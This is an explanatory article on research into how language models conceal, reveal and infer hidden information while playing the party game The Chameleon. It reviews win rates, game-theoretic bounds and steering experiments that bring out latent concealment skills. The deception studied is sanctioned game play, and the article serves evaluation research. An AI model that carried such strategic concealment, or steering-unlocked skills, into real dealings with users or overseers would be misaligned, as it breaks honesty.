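# Do open-weight language models have strategic skills that their default play does not show?

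## What is the claim, and what is The Chameleon?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies now use these models as agents, which take actions on someone's behalf. Some of that work, such as negotiating a contract, involves dealing with parties whose aims the agent does not know. Information control means choosing how much to reveal to each party. Party games with hidden roles are convenient for studying it because the rules determine who knows what.

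In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had language models play one such game, The Chameleon, against each other. In this game, a group tries to expose an impostor without giving away a secret word. The researchers also altered the internal computations of two of the models during play. They concluded that these models lack strong strategic information control "by default, but contain latent skills for strategic gameplay that can be unleashed". Unaltered teams lost nearly every game, and even when they voted correctly, the impostor usually guessed the secret word. The alteration made that guess fail more often.

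The conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model plays weakly by default, that is, when someone gives it the rules and asks it to play, with no added instruction, internal alteration or extra training. Counting wins can test this. The second is that an intervention inside the model changes its play. Comparing games with and without the intervention can settle this. The third is an inference that the skill must already have been there because the intervention worked. This inference is shaky, because an intervention could change play without uncovering a skill, just as a sedative can make a person's answers vaguer without revealing a talent for discretion.

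Karabag and colleagues introduce the conclusion with "this suggests", so they present it as an interpretation of their data. They also hypothesise, more specifically, that the models understand internally how to conceal but act on that understanding weakly, because they misjudge how their own actions affect the other players.

The claim rests on two models, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta and Qwen3 32B from Alibaba, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both are modest by current standards. The experiments used quantized versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on less hardware. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also played, but their games are evidence only about default play. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026), a three-page extended abstract of the work published at a conference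 on multi-agent systems, kept the theory and the default games but left out the internal alterations and the conclusion about latent skills.

### The rules, and one game

The Chameleon is a commercial board game for four to six people. In the version for language models there are usually four players, and a round goes like this:

1. Everyone sees a category and a list of 16 candidate words.
2. Chance picks one player as the chameleon and one word as the secret. The other three players learn the secret word, but they do not learn who their teammates are. The chameleon learns only that it is the chameleon.
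3. The players speak in a random order. Each gives a one-word clue, having heard all the earlier clues, and the chameleon has to give one too.
4. All four vote at the same time on who the chameleon is.
5. If the vote falls on the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If it falls on the chameleon, the chameleon gets a second chance: one guess at the secret word, with the list and all the clues in view. A correct guess wins it the game.

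So the non-chameleons win only if they catch the chameleon and it then fails to guess the secret.

Karabag and colleagues change a few of the publisher's rules in Big Potato's *How to Play The Chameleon*. They cut the several minutes of discussion before the vote and break ties at random instead of leaving them to the dealer. They also count either kind of escape as a full win, whereas the publisher gives the chameleon two points for going undetected and one for escaping by guessing the word. Cutting the discussion probably matters most, because a person can use it to defend a clue that was too obscure, while a model in these experiments has only one word to earn its teammates' trust.

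Karabag and colleagues print the record of one game from the point of view of player 3, a GPT-4.1 non-chameleon. The category was Historical Periods, whose list included the Stone Age, the Renaissance, the Victorian era and the Cold War, and the secret was "industrial revolution". Player 1 said "Factory", player 2 said "Steam", player 3 said "Textiles" and player 4 said "Coal". Player 3 then voted for player 2.

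Suppose the vote was right and the others agreed. Player 2 now has to guess the secret from 16 periods, using the clues "Factory", "Textiles" and "Coal". A competent guesser would very likely get it, though the Victorian era is a conceivable alternative. Now suppose the chameleon was player 4. It had heard three clues that almost named the secret, so it could say "Coal" without any inside knowledge. A revealing clue therefore hurts the team in two ways, by helping the chameleon blend in before the vote and guess the word after it.

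The models' prompt includes the publisher's advice that an obvious word may tip off the chameleon and a cryptic one may draw suspicion. This advice appears twice, once with the rules and again when a player's turn comes. So in these experiments, a model playing by default has just read a description of the dilemma.

### What a good clue has to do

A non-chameleon has to give a clue that is ambiguous to the right degree. If it said the secret word, its teammates would trust it, but the chameleon would have the answer. If it said something empty, the chameleon would learn nothing, but its teammates would have no reason to think it knew the word. A clue that points to the wrong word would also fail, because it looks to the teammates just like a chameleon's mistake. This makes the game different from most tests of deception in language models, in which the model has to state something false.

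A toy calculation gives a feel for the trade-off. Suppose that every clue fits exactly $m$ of the 16 words and rules out the rest. A chameleon who has to speak first picks such a clue blind, so its clue fits the secret word with probability $m/16$, and a misfit exposes it. If its opponents' clues all fit the same $m$ words, its later guess succeeds with probability $1/m$. The chance that the chameleon both exposes itself and guesses wrong is then

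$$\left(1-\frac{m}{16}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

This is zero at $m=1$, where the clue names the secret, and at $m=16$, where the clue fits everything. It peaks at 9/16 when $m=4$. That figure overstates the team's chances, because it assumes that the chameleon speaks first, that three players who cannot confer keep to the same four words, and that the chameleon learns nothing from the vote against it. But it shows why the best clue is between these extremes.

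A chameleon who speaks later has a similar problem. Repeating an earlier clue is fairly safe, but the others may notice that it added nothing. A specific clue based on a guess about the secret looks more convincing, unless the guess is wrong.

Real clues fit words to a degree, and Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, a benchmark based on the game, turned the requirement into a score for a single message. A model sees the category, a list of 10 to 12 words and the secret, and writes a message of at most five words. Two simulated readers then judge it. An ally, who knows the secret, has to pick the real message out of a line-up with five decoys that contain no knowledge of the secret. A chameleon, who does not know the secret, spreads its probability over the candidate words. *Utility* is the probability that the ally gives to the real message, and *leakage* is the probability that the chameleon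 gives to the secret word. Avsian and Heck rescale both so that blind guessing counts as 0 and certainty as 1, and combine them:

$$\text{score} = \text{utility} \times (1 - \text{leakage}).$$

If the ally assigns 90% probability to the real message, where random guessing would give one in six, utility is 0.88. If the chameleon assigns 25% to the secret in a list of 12, leakage is about 0.18. The score is utility times one minus leakage, here about 0.72, so either low utility or high leakage is enough to make it low.

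Their example of a good message is "rabbit" for the secret word "hat". Someone who knows the word thinks of the magic trick at once, while someone checking a list of candidates has to find the connection first. This only partly protects the secret, because a patient chameleon can test the clue against each word in turn. Giving a good clue is a strategic skill, and more than a matter of vocabulary, because it depends on guessing what a particular listener will work out.

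### Looking inside a model, and changing what is there

We can't tell from a bad clue alone whether the model lacked the means to find a better one or had the means and did not use them, so it helps to look at what happens inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for each word fragment. The vectors from the intermediate layers are the model's hidden states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, records the hidden states at the last fragment of the prompt, just before the model acts, because any information that shapes the move has to reach that point.

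A linear probe is a tool for reading hidden states. The experimenter collects many games in which the fact of interest, such as the chameleon's identity, is known, and fits a simple predictor of that fact to the hidden states $h$. The simplest predictor is a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ chosen to match the known facts as closely as possible. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. If the predictor also works on games outside its training data, then the hidden states carried the fact in a readily available form. Sobotka and colleagues keep their probes linear because a powerful predictor might solve the game by itself, and its success would then be poor evidence about the language model.

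They compare a model's internal belief, the estimate that a probe recovers, with its verbal belief, the answer it gives to a direct question about the same fact. They use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense of an estimate of something hidden that matters for choosing a move, and they explicitly do not equate it with belief as philosophers of mind use the word.

A successful probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. Steering is a way to test that. The experimenter adds a fixed vector $v$, the steering vector, to the hidden states while the model runs:

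$$h' = h + s\,v,$$

where the number $s$ sets the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is to run the model on contrasting prompts, for instance one that asks for cryptic clues and one that asks for revealing ones, and to subtract the average hidden state under one prompt from the average under the other. During the actual game the prompt asks for neither. If the clues nevertheless become more cryptic, the added vector caused the change, because the prompt and the model's parameters are the same as before. Karabag and colleagues altered their two models in this way.

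Both techniques require access to the numbers inside the model, so the work depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, record its hidden states and overwrite them. Outsiders can prompt closed models such as GPT-5 but cannot probe or steer them, because they receive only the output, though the developers could run the same experiments in-house. Outside researchers are limited to the open models they can afford to run, which for Sobotka and colleagues meant three with fewer than 100 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B.

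### Latent and absent skills

A latent capability is a skill that a model has the internal means for but does not show by default. An absent capability is one that the model would have to be taught because it lacks those means. Similarly, a bilingual person speaking English can switch to French on request, while someone who never learned French would need lessons. A stranger who has only heard them speak English cannot tell which of them knows French.

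Elicitation means getting a model to show a skill it already has, by prompting, steering or light training. The word is often used more broadly. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and setting up several copies of a model to criticise each other. This definition suits an institute that wants to know the most a model could do in the hands of a skilled or malicious user. It is too broad for deciding whether a skill was latent, because a model that solves a problem with a Python interpreter may have succeeded partly because of the interpreter.

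Training raises a similar difficulty, since a little may bring out a skill the model already has, while a lot may teach it a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* and *Bits That Count* both try to tell these cases apart by how much a model has to learn before the skill appears.

The distinction matters in practice because if a skill is latent, tests of default behaviour understate what the model can do, which is the error that the AI Security Institute most wants to avoid. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take the parameters back, so anyone who finds the right prompt or vector can use a latent skill.

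In The Chameleon, though, it matters which skill is supposed to be latent. Most models that can follow the instruction "be cryptic" presumably have some ability to produce a vague word. It is much harder to judge how vague to be, given the list, the earlier clues and what the chameleon could infer from them. A steering vector that pushes every clue the same way could bring out the ability to be vague in a model that cannot judge how vague to be.

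## How well could a team play The Chameleon?

We can call the models' play weak only if we have some idea of what good play could achieve. Karabag and colleagues analyze mathematically how often the non-chameleons could win with a plan agreed in advance. In their analysis, all the players meet before the game and settle on how the non-chameleons will give clues and vote. Roles are then dealt at random, so the chameleon knows the plan but not the secret word, and it may respond in whatever way hurts the team most.

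We assume the chameleon knows the team's plan because the game would be trivial otherwise. The team could share a private codebook in which "blue" stands for pizza and "Tuesday" for sushi, and its players would recognise each other at once without telling the chameleon anything. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point for games in which a majority has to find out who its own members are. If the hidden adversary had to fix its strategy first, the team could agree on a passphrase and unmask it in the opening round, so the paper also makes the team commit first. For language models, assuming that the chameleon knows the plan is natural when it is a copy of the same model, because it can work out what it would have said in the others' place. The assumption is a rougher approximation when the chameleon is a different model.

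The team knows the secret word and the chameleon doesn't, and a shared secret can help a team a lot. In an example by Carminati and colleagues, three players, two on the team and one adversary, each get a card and then elect a winner by majority vote. The team wins at most two thirds of the time if its cards are identical, but always wins if they carry two different marks. Everyone announces a mark, and the adversary can at best duplicate one of the team's two, so the player whose announcement is unique must belong to the team. In The Chameleon, the secret word could serve as such a mark, but announcing it would give the chameleon the answer.

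### The plan of saying nothing

The crudest plan ignores the secret word. Every non-chameleon gives a clue that would be the same whatever the secret was, and everyone votes for player 1. With $N$ players and $K$ words, player 1 is the chameleon with probability $1/N$, and a chameleon who has learned nothing guesses wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$. For four players and 16 words the team wins

$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{15}{16}\approx 23\%$$

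of its games. Karabag and colleagues use this figure as their baseline, and the models in their experiments won between 0% and 6% against a GPT-5 chameleon.

The team can reach 23% without agreeing to vote for player 1, which matters because the models never had a chance to agree on anything. If every player instead votes at random for one of the other three, with ties broken at random, the chameleon's own vote cannot help it, because its three possible targets are interchangeable. Everyone is then in the same position, so the vote falls on the chameleon a quarter of the time, which again gives the 23%.

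The baseline does need all three teammates to avoid revealing the secret, since the clue "Whopper" from any one of them would give away Burger King. This would be hard for three strangers to coordinate, but easier for three copies of one model, which tend to reason alike. The rules also require a word related to the secret. The category name arguably qualifies, though using it would annoy human players.

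A general result gives the same number. Carminati and colleagues prove that with one adversary among $n$ players, hiding the roles divides the team's chance of winning by at most $n$, because the team can always pick a suspect and play as if that guess were right. If everyone knew who the chameleon was, a silent team would win 15/16 of its games, and a quarter of that is 23%.

### Concealing plans

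A player's plan can fall anywhere between staying silent and naming the word. Karabag and colleagues first study stationary plans, in which a player ignores the earlier clues. For each possible secret $w$, such a plan has a probability distribution $D^w$ over clues, from which each non-chameleon draws independently. How much a clue reveals about the secret depends on how different these distributions are.

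One measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL(D^{w}\,\|\,D^{w'})=\sum_r D^{w}(r)\,\log\frac{D^{w}(r)}{D^{w'}(r)},$$

which is the average strength of the evidence that one clue provides for $w$ over $w'$ when $w$ is the secret. A plan is *$\alpha$-KL pairwise concealing* if this number is at most $\alpha$ for every pair of words on the list. At $\alpha=0$ the clues carry no information. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 still means a faint hint: if there were only two possible clues, the team could use one of them 61% of the time for pizza and 39% of the time for sushi. A clue that is possible for one secret and impossible for another makes the divergence infinite, so a concealing plan can never rule a word out.

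Proposition 1 limits what such a plan can win. For every concealing plan the chameleon has a reply that holds the team to

$$\Pr(\text{team wins})\le\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)\alpha}{K}}.$$

The chameleon can respond by picking a random word from the list and giving a clue as if that word were the secret. Because clues for different words look alike, the four clues look almost the same whichever player is the chameleon. So the vote falls on a given player nearly as often when that player is innocent as when that player is the chameleon. The four players' chances of being voted for add up to one, so the team can't catch the chameleon much more often than $1/N$. With four players, 16 words and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula gives 31%.

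The printed proof has a slip, however. When it adds up the error over all the seats, it divides by $N$ once too often. Done correctly, the sum gives

$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)\alpha}{K}},$$

which is 48% for the same numbers. A plan that reveals almost nothing still cannot do much better than a quarter, so the qualitative point survives for small $\alpha$. But the corrected bound no longer shrinks towards zero as more players join, as the published one does.

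Proposition 2 covers the second chance. Against a concealing plan, no method of guessing finds the secret with a probability above

$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\sqrt{(N-1)\alpha}.$$

If the clues for pizza and sushi are nearly the same, a chameleon who often answers "pizza" when that is right must also answer "pizza" fairly often when the secret is sushi, so it cannot be right about every word. For $\alpha=0.1$, its chance of guessing the secret is at most 58%, against 6% for a blind guess, so even faint hints may add up over three clues.

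### Revealing plans

For the other end of the range Karabag and colleagues switch to the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$L1(D^{w},D^{w'})=\sum_r\left|D^{w}(r)-D^{w'}(r)\right|.$$

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no clue in common. A plan is *$\alpha$-L1 pairwise revealing* if the distance is at least $\alpha$ for every pair of words. Proposition 3 has the chameleon hold such a plan, for $\alpha\ge1$, to

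$$\Pr(\text{team wins})\le 6\,(K-1)\,\Bigl(\tfrac{2}{\alpha}-1\Bigr)^{\alpha(N-1)/(2(\alpha-1))}.$$

Here the chameleon wins by guessing the secret word, even if the vote goes against it. For each pair of words, it sorts the possible clues into three bins: those likelier under the first word, those likelier under the second, and those equally likely under both. It then counts the clues it has heard in each bin and picks the word whose expected counts match better than those of every rival word. As more teammates give clues, the proportions in each bin become more stable, and the chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially.

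Three teammates are too few for the counts to be stable. At $\alpha=1.5$, where clues are very distinct, the formula gives a bound of 0.64 for four players and 16 words. A team that won 64% of its games would be superb, so the bound is almost uninformative for a game this small.

Even 0.64 is too favourable to the theorem. The proof relies on an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 and that Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate. It limits how far observed frequencies stray from the true ones. For three bins and the margin of $\alpha/2$ that the proof uses, it yields

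$$6(K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{(N-1)\,\alpha^2\varphi}{16}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is a factor that grows as the clues become more lopsided. The proposition has $\alpha/2$ where this has $\alpha^2/16$, although $\alpha^2/16$ also appears in the appendix, one step before the end of the proof. The difference is large. With the inequality's own constants the bound at $\alpha=1.5$ is about 36, and since no probability exceeds 1, that is no limit at all. It would take 16 players to bring it below 1, or, with four players, an $\alpha$ above roughly 1.995 out of 2.

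A small counterexample shows that the published constant is wrong as well as unproved. It has six players and two words, each teammate's clue points to the right word seven times in eight, and everyone votes for player 1. The distance between the two distributions is exactly 1.5. The chameleon guesses wrong only if at least three of the five clues mislead it, which happens in 1.6% of games, and the vote catches it in a sixth of those. The team therefore wins 0.27% of games, more than the formula's maximum of 0.16%. The difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it means the bound can't be trusted to give exact numbers in other cases.

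Revealing plans are still bad. Suppose that each clue fits the secret and three other words, and that each teammate picks those three at random. The L1 distance is then 1.6. A wrong word fits any given clue with probability 1/5 and all three clues with probability 1/125, so on average only 0.12 of the 15 wrong words fit all three. The chameleon therefore guesses right at least 94% of the time. Each clue is vague on its own, leaving four candidates, but three clues chosen independently usually leave only the secret word.

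### A plan that builds on earlier clues

Teammates can fix this by listening to each other, as they do in the plan described in Proposition 4. Each clue names a set of words that are still possible. Karabag and colleagues assume that the number of words is $K=l(N+1)$ for some whole number $l$, so the nearest match to the real game is 15 words with four players and $l=3$. A round runs as follows.

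1. Player 1 strikes three words off the list at random, never the secret, and names the 12 that remain.
2. Player 2 strikes three of those 12 in the same way. Player 3 goes from nine words to six, and player 4 from six to three.
3. When its turn comes, the chameleon has to strike three words too, without knowing which one to spare. If it strikes the secret, its opponents notice at once. Those who have yet to speak say nothing more of use, and the team votes for the chameleon.
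4. If the secret survives all four turns, the team has learned nothing about who the chameleon is, and everyone votes for player 1.

A chameleon that strikes the wrong number of words reveals itself, so it has to strike the right number. To the chameleon, the surviving words are all equally likely, so no choice of words to strike is better than another. If the group votes for it, it always has to guess among three words, either the three left at the end or the three it struck itself. It therefore guesses wrong two times in three.

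| Chameleon speaks | Words in play before its turn | Chance that it strikes the secret | Chance that the team catches it | Chance that the team wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1/5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Second | 12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Third | 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Fourth | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The average over the four seats is 25/72, or 34.7%. Proposition 4 puts it slightly lower, because it replaces the sum of these fractions with a logarithm:

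$$\Pr(\text{team wins})\ge\frac{\log(N+1)+0.4}{N}\cdot\frac{l-1}{l},$$

which gives 33%. In ordinary play a chameleon is glad to speak late, having heard more. Here, apart from the first seat, where the default vote always catches it, speaking late is more dangerous, because fewer words remain and it still has to strike three.

A team could do better than this. In a cruder plan for the full 16 words, player 1 names four words that include the secret, and the others say "in" or "out". The team votes for anyone who gets this wrong, or for player 2 if nobody does. A chameleon in the third or fourth seat always escapes, but the team wins 11/16 of the games in which the chameleon speaks first and 3/4 of those in which it speaks second, for an average of 36%. The exact optimum may be hard to find. Carminati and colleagues solve five- and six-player versions of Avalon, another hidden-role game,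 but their general method needs private messages between players. They prove that with only public messages the problem is NP-hard in general, so it probably has no efficient algorithm.

### Which of these numbers can judge a model?

A win rate of 33% or 36% would be an unfair target, because the plans behind these figures require the players to agree beforehand on what a clue means, how to pass and whom to vote for when nothing is wrong. The players also need a way to pick out 12 of the 15 words on the list. There are 455 such sets, and English has no single word for most of them. Carminati and colleagues similarly expect that optimal communication in hidden-role games generally is likely to look more like a cryptographic protocol than a conversation. Three copies of a model that have just read the rules have only ordinary word associations to go on, so the 23% baseline is the only one of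 these figures they could reach without a prior agreement.

The propositions about concealing and revealing also fit real play badly because a plan counts as either one only if it meets the definition for every pair of words on the list. The game's Sports card has both "football" and "soccer". A team that says "goal" for either word does little to distinguish them, so its plan is hardly revealing. But "goal" nearly rules out "sailing", so the plan isn't concealing either. Most sensible clue-giving probably falls between the two. Models also see the earlier clues before they choose their own, while the first three propositions assume that players ignore them.

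In the 2026 extended abstract, Karabag and colleagues combine the revealing bound with the models' results and "deduce" that the models reveal too much. The bound can't support that conclusion in a four-player game. Even a perfect version of it would show only that revealing leads to losing. It wouldn't show that the models lose because they reveal too much, since a team that concealed everything would also lose most of its games.

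Proposition 2 is more useful here because we can use its contrapositive. If the team's members chose their clues independently and a chameleon finds the secret more than 58% of the time, the team's plan was not concealing at $\alpha=0.1$. But that shows only that the clues leaked some information about the secret, which good clues have to do.

The strongest argument needs no theorem about strategies at all. Call the share of games in which the vote finds the chameleon the identification ratio, and the share of those that the chameleon still wins by guessing the second-chance win ratio. Then

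$$\text{team's win rate}=\text{identification ratio}\times(1-\text{second-chance win ratio}).$$

A team that caught the chameleon in every game would still have to keep the second-chance win ratio below about 77% to match the 23% it could get by staying silent. In the games against GPT-5, that ratio was 82% or more for every model. With the clues the teams gave, even perfect detection could not have brought them up to that baseline.

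## How do models play by default?

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games for each pairing of a team with a chameleon. One model filled all three non-chameleon seats, each in a separate conversation, so the teammates had the same training and received the same clues but shared nothing else. The chameleon was either another copy of that model or GPT-5, the common opponent for all six teams. A program drew the category, the secret word and the speaking order at random for each game. Of the 74 categories, 20 came from the published game, and GPT-4o wrote the other 54.

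Every model except GPT-5 ran at temperature zero, which means it always picked the likeliest next word fragment. GPT-5 (at its low effort setting) and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason in writing before they answered, while the other four had to give their clue immediately. The results exclude invalid games, such as those in which an answer and its reasoning together exceeded 5,000 word fragments. These exclusions removed 16% of games for GPT-5's team, up to 17% for Gemini's, and no more than 5% for any other team.

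| Team | Wins against its own copy | Identification ratio | Second-chance win ratio | Wins against GPT-5 | Identification ratio | Second-chance win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 58% | 96% | 3% | 45% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 66% | 91% | 1% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 57% | 92% | 6% | 35% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 44% | 86% | 5% | 29% | 82% |
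| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 38% | 71% | 2% | 23% | 91% |

A team loses if it fails to vote out the chameleon, or if the chameleon is caught but then names the secret. Llama's team caught a Llama chameleon in 44% of games, and the chameleon failed to name the secret in 14% of those, so the team won 6% of games. It would have won 14% if it had always caught the chameleon but its clues had still leaked the secret as often, and 41% if it had leaked nothing but caught the chameleon no more often. Avoiding all leaks is unrealistic, because teammates recognise each other by their specific clues, but the comparison shows that leaks lowered the win rate more than poor detection did.

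A hundred games are enough to distinguish these results from the 23% of games that a silent team would win. The best result in the table, Qwen3's 11 wins out of 100, is consistent with a true win rate of at most about 19%.

That 11% win rate also overstates how well Qwen3 conceals the secret. The same team won only 2% of games against a GPT-5 chameleon, which was harder to spot. After a correct vote, GPT-5 guessed the secret 91% of the time, compared with 71% for a Qwen3 chameleon. These two ratios are based on about 22 and 38 games respectively, so the gap is uncertain. But older models that Karabag and colleagues tested did better against a GPT-3.5 Turbo chameleon than against any other, which also suggests that a second-chance ratio depends on the chameleon as well as on the clues.

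Stronger models did not keep the secret word better when the same model played the chameleon, and GPT-5 was possibly the worst of the six at keeping it. When GPT-5 was the chameleon and was caught, it named the word in all of roughly 54 games against a GPT-5 team, but in only about 23 of 28 against a Llama team. GPT-5 was, however, the best of the six at passing for a player who knows the secret. The other five models' teams caught it 13 to 23 percentage points less often than they caught copies of themselves.

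Karabag and colleagues write that the teams found the chameleon significantly more often than the 25% expected from random voting. For the two open-weight models, this is true only when they play against copies of themselves. Against GPT-5, Llama found the chameleon 29% of the time and Qwen3 23%, both indistinguishable from chance. These models therefore have trouble detecting the chameleon as well as keeping the secret.

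Llama also played itself at tables of other sizes. The columns for a silent team and a random vote come from the formulas for the silent plan.

| Players | Team wins | Silent team would win | Identification ratio | Random vote would give | Second-chance win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 31% | 68% | 33% | 79% |
| 4 | 6% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 86% |
| 6 | 3% | 16% | 40% | 17% | 92% |
| 8 | 3% | 12% | 27% | 13% | 89% |

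The falling win rate agrees with Karabag and colleagues' bounds, as they say, but random voting would also do worse as players are added. Llama detects the chameleon at roughly twice the random rate for every number of players. The chameleon's success at guessing the secret, shown in the last column, is more informative. With three players, the chameleon hears only two clues from players who know the secret, yet it guesses correctly 79% of the time. With eight players, that rate is only ten points higher.

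### One clue is usually enough

To test how quickly the secret word is revealed, Karabag and colleagues took the clues from 100 games between copies of GPT-4.1 and varied how many of them a GPT-4.1 chameleon saw. It named the word about 85% of the time from the first non-chameleon's clue alone and about 95% of the time from all three clues. A clue that fitted four of the 16 words equally well, the best choice in the earlier toy calculation, would have let it name the word 25% of the time.

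In ordinary play, for example, Llama's three players gave the clues "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty" for Burger King, which was on a list of fast-food chains. For Machu Picchu they said "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru", and for pizza "Cheese", "Italy" and "Oven". "Bun" would have been a decent clue, since it also fits McDonald's, Wendy's and Five Guys, but "Whopper" had already identified Burger King.

Later clues seem to be vaguer, and not just because there is little left to reveal. When the researchers replaced the first clue with one from a later player, the chameleon's accuracy dropped significantly. They suggest that the models may notice how much has been revealed and change strategy. The drop fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the first speaker uses the most obvious association, so the next player has to use the second most obvious. Asking first speakers for their second choice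 of clue would help distinguish the two explanations.

There is a worry about letting GPT-4.1 read GPT-4.1's clues, which is that two copies of a model may share odd associations that nobody else would follow. A second test gets round this by replacing the chameleon with web-search counts. For each candidate word $w$ and clue $r_i$, Karabag and colleagues counted the search results that contain both, divided by the results that contain $w$, and multiplied across clues:

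$$\Pr(w\mid r_1,\dots,r_m)\ \propto\ \prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\#(r_i\text{ and }w)}{\#w}.$$

In games between copies of GPT-4o, this formula ranked the secret word first after a single clue about 40% of the time, against 6% for a blind guess. GPT-4o chameleons, which had all the clues, guessed the word 87% of the time. The 40% figure surely underestimates how much the first clue reveals, because page counts measure association only crudely. But it shows that much of the leak comes from ordinary associations between words, which any reader could follow.

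Further clues made the formula more confident, but its top choice was not right much more often. Karabag and colleagues again interpret this as a possible sign that later players were being strategic. I am more cautious, because the formula treats the clues as independent even though each player has heard the earlier ones.

Both tests used OpenAI's models. For Llama and Qwen3, the evidence that clues give too much away comes from the second-chance ratio and the clues themselves. There is no evidence that these models differ from OpenAI's in this respect.

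### Could the set-up be to blame?

Neither the prompt's wording nor a lack of time to think is a good explanation for why models give away the secret word. The prompt asks each player for a word "related to the secret word", which a model trained to be helpful may treat as a request for the best association, but it also warns twice that an obvious word will help the chameleon. Karabag and colleagues found that explicitly telling the models to be cryptic had only a modest effect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before they answered and still gave the word away.

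The lack of a prior agreement is a better explanation. Suppose two teammates are going to give clues as plain as "Whopper". A vague clue from the third player can't protect the secret, because the chameleon will hear the other two clues. It can only draw suspicion to that player, and a wrong vote loses the game, so the third player's best choice is to be plain too. Three players who expect plain clues from each other could therefore each choose sensibly and still lose nearly every game. This may account for some of the losses, but it doesn't explain why copies of one model would come to expect plain clues after reading a warning against them, when few partners should be easier to predict than a copy of oneself.

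Avsian and Heck's benchmark scores a single message, without teammates, and the models still leak the secret. On a scale from 0 to 100, leakage was 50 for GPT-5.4 and 69 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the open-weight models, it ranged from 57 for GPT-OSS 120B to 75 for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the secret was "dog", on a list with cat, horse and lion, one message was "Fetch". When it was "green", one message was "Grass". Both gave the secret away almost completely. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 12 for leakage, but its messages were hardly more informative to the ally than a random word.

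Here, however, the prompt causes much of the leaking. The model is told that its message should "strongly hint at the secret word" and set the secret apart from the other candidates, and then to think about what "uniquely characterizes" the secret. A model that follows these instructions will leak. The human participants, who were paid crowdworkers, were instead told not to make the answer obvious and advised against naming the most distinctive feature. Avsian and Heck also collected three human messages for each word and counted only the best one. The human score of 59, against 35 for the best model (Gemma 3 27B), is therefore weak evidence that people are better at this task.

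Avsian and Heck also compared the models with a bare synonym for the category, which takes no skill, and the result depended on the decoys in the ally's line-up. With decoys from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, the synonym scored 28 and beat seven of the nine models. Its score fell to 14, below all six of the models they retested, when a language model wrote the decoys.

The clues in these experiments look worse than they might against people, because the listeners are language models, which are very good at word association. When Avsian and Heck asked people to play the chameleon, individuals found the secret from a message 45% of the time, and a vote among five of them found it 68% of the time. Some clues that fail against another model might be good enough against one distracted person, but an agent that negotiates with other agents can't rely on that.

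### When the players can talk

Karabag and colleagues removed the discussion before the vote, so their models may not have had a fair chance to work out whom to trust. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tests ten models on 22 social games, including a five-player Chameleon that keeps a discussion, with each player speaking once between the clues and the vote. Seven of the models were open-weight, from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models played with their reasoning mode off.

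For every model tested, the chameleon won between 90% and 100% of games when that model filled every seat. The team would have done better by staying silent, which would have limited the chameleon to 81%.

Five of the ten small models sometimes made the obvious mistake of giving the secret word itself as their clue, and Qwen3 1.7B did so in every game. In one game, where the secret was "sleet", all four of its non-chameleons said "sleet". GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret as a clue, but they named it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them told the table that all four clues pointed to rugby.

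This can happen because a player who accuses someone has to say why, and the natural argument is that the other clues fit the secret and the accused player's clue does not. He and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt never warns players that the chameleon reads the discussion. Still, the rules list the chameleon among the speakers, so a careful player could infer that it does.

In games where nobody had used the secret word as a clue, a caught chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if someone had named it in the discussion and 15% of the time if nobody had. The 15% is far below the 82% or more that GPT-5 achieved from clues alone, most likely because the models in this tournament are weaker guessers. Four of the ten have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and chameleons missed the word 37% of the time even after somebody had said it in the discussion.

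The tournament also confirms the second weakness of open-weight models, which is that they struggle to identify the chameleon. GPT-5-mini cast 82% of its votes for the chameleon, compared with 25% for random voting. Of the seven open-weight models, only Gemma 3 27B did reliably better than random, with 37%, while Qwen3 32B scored 24%.

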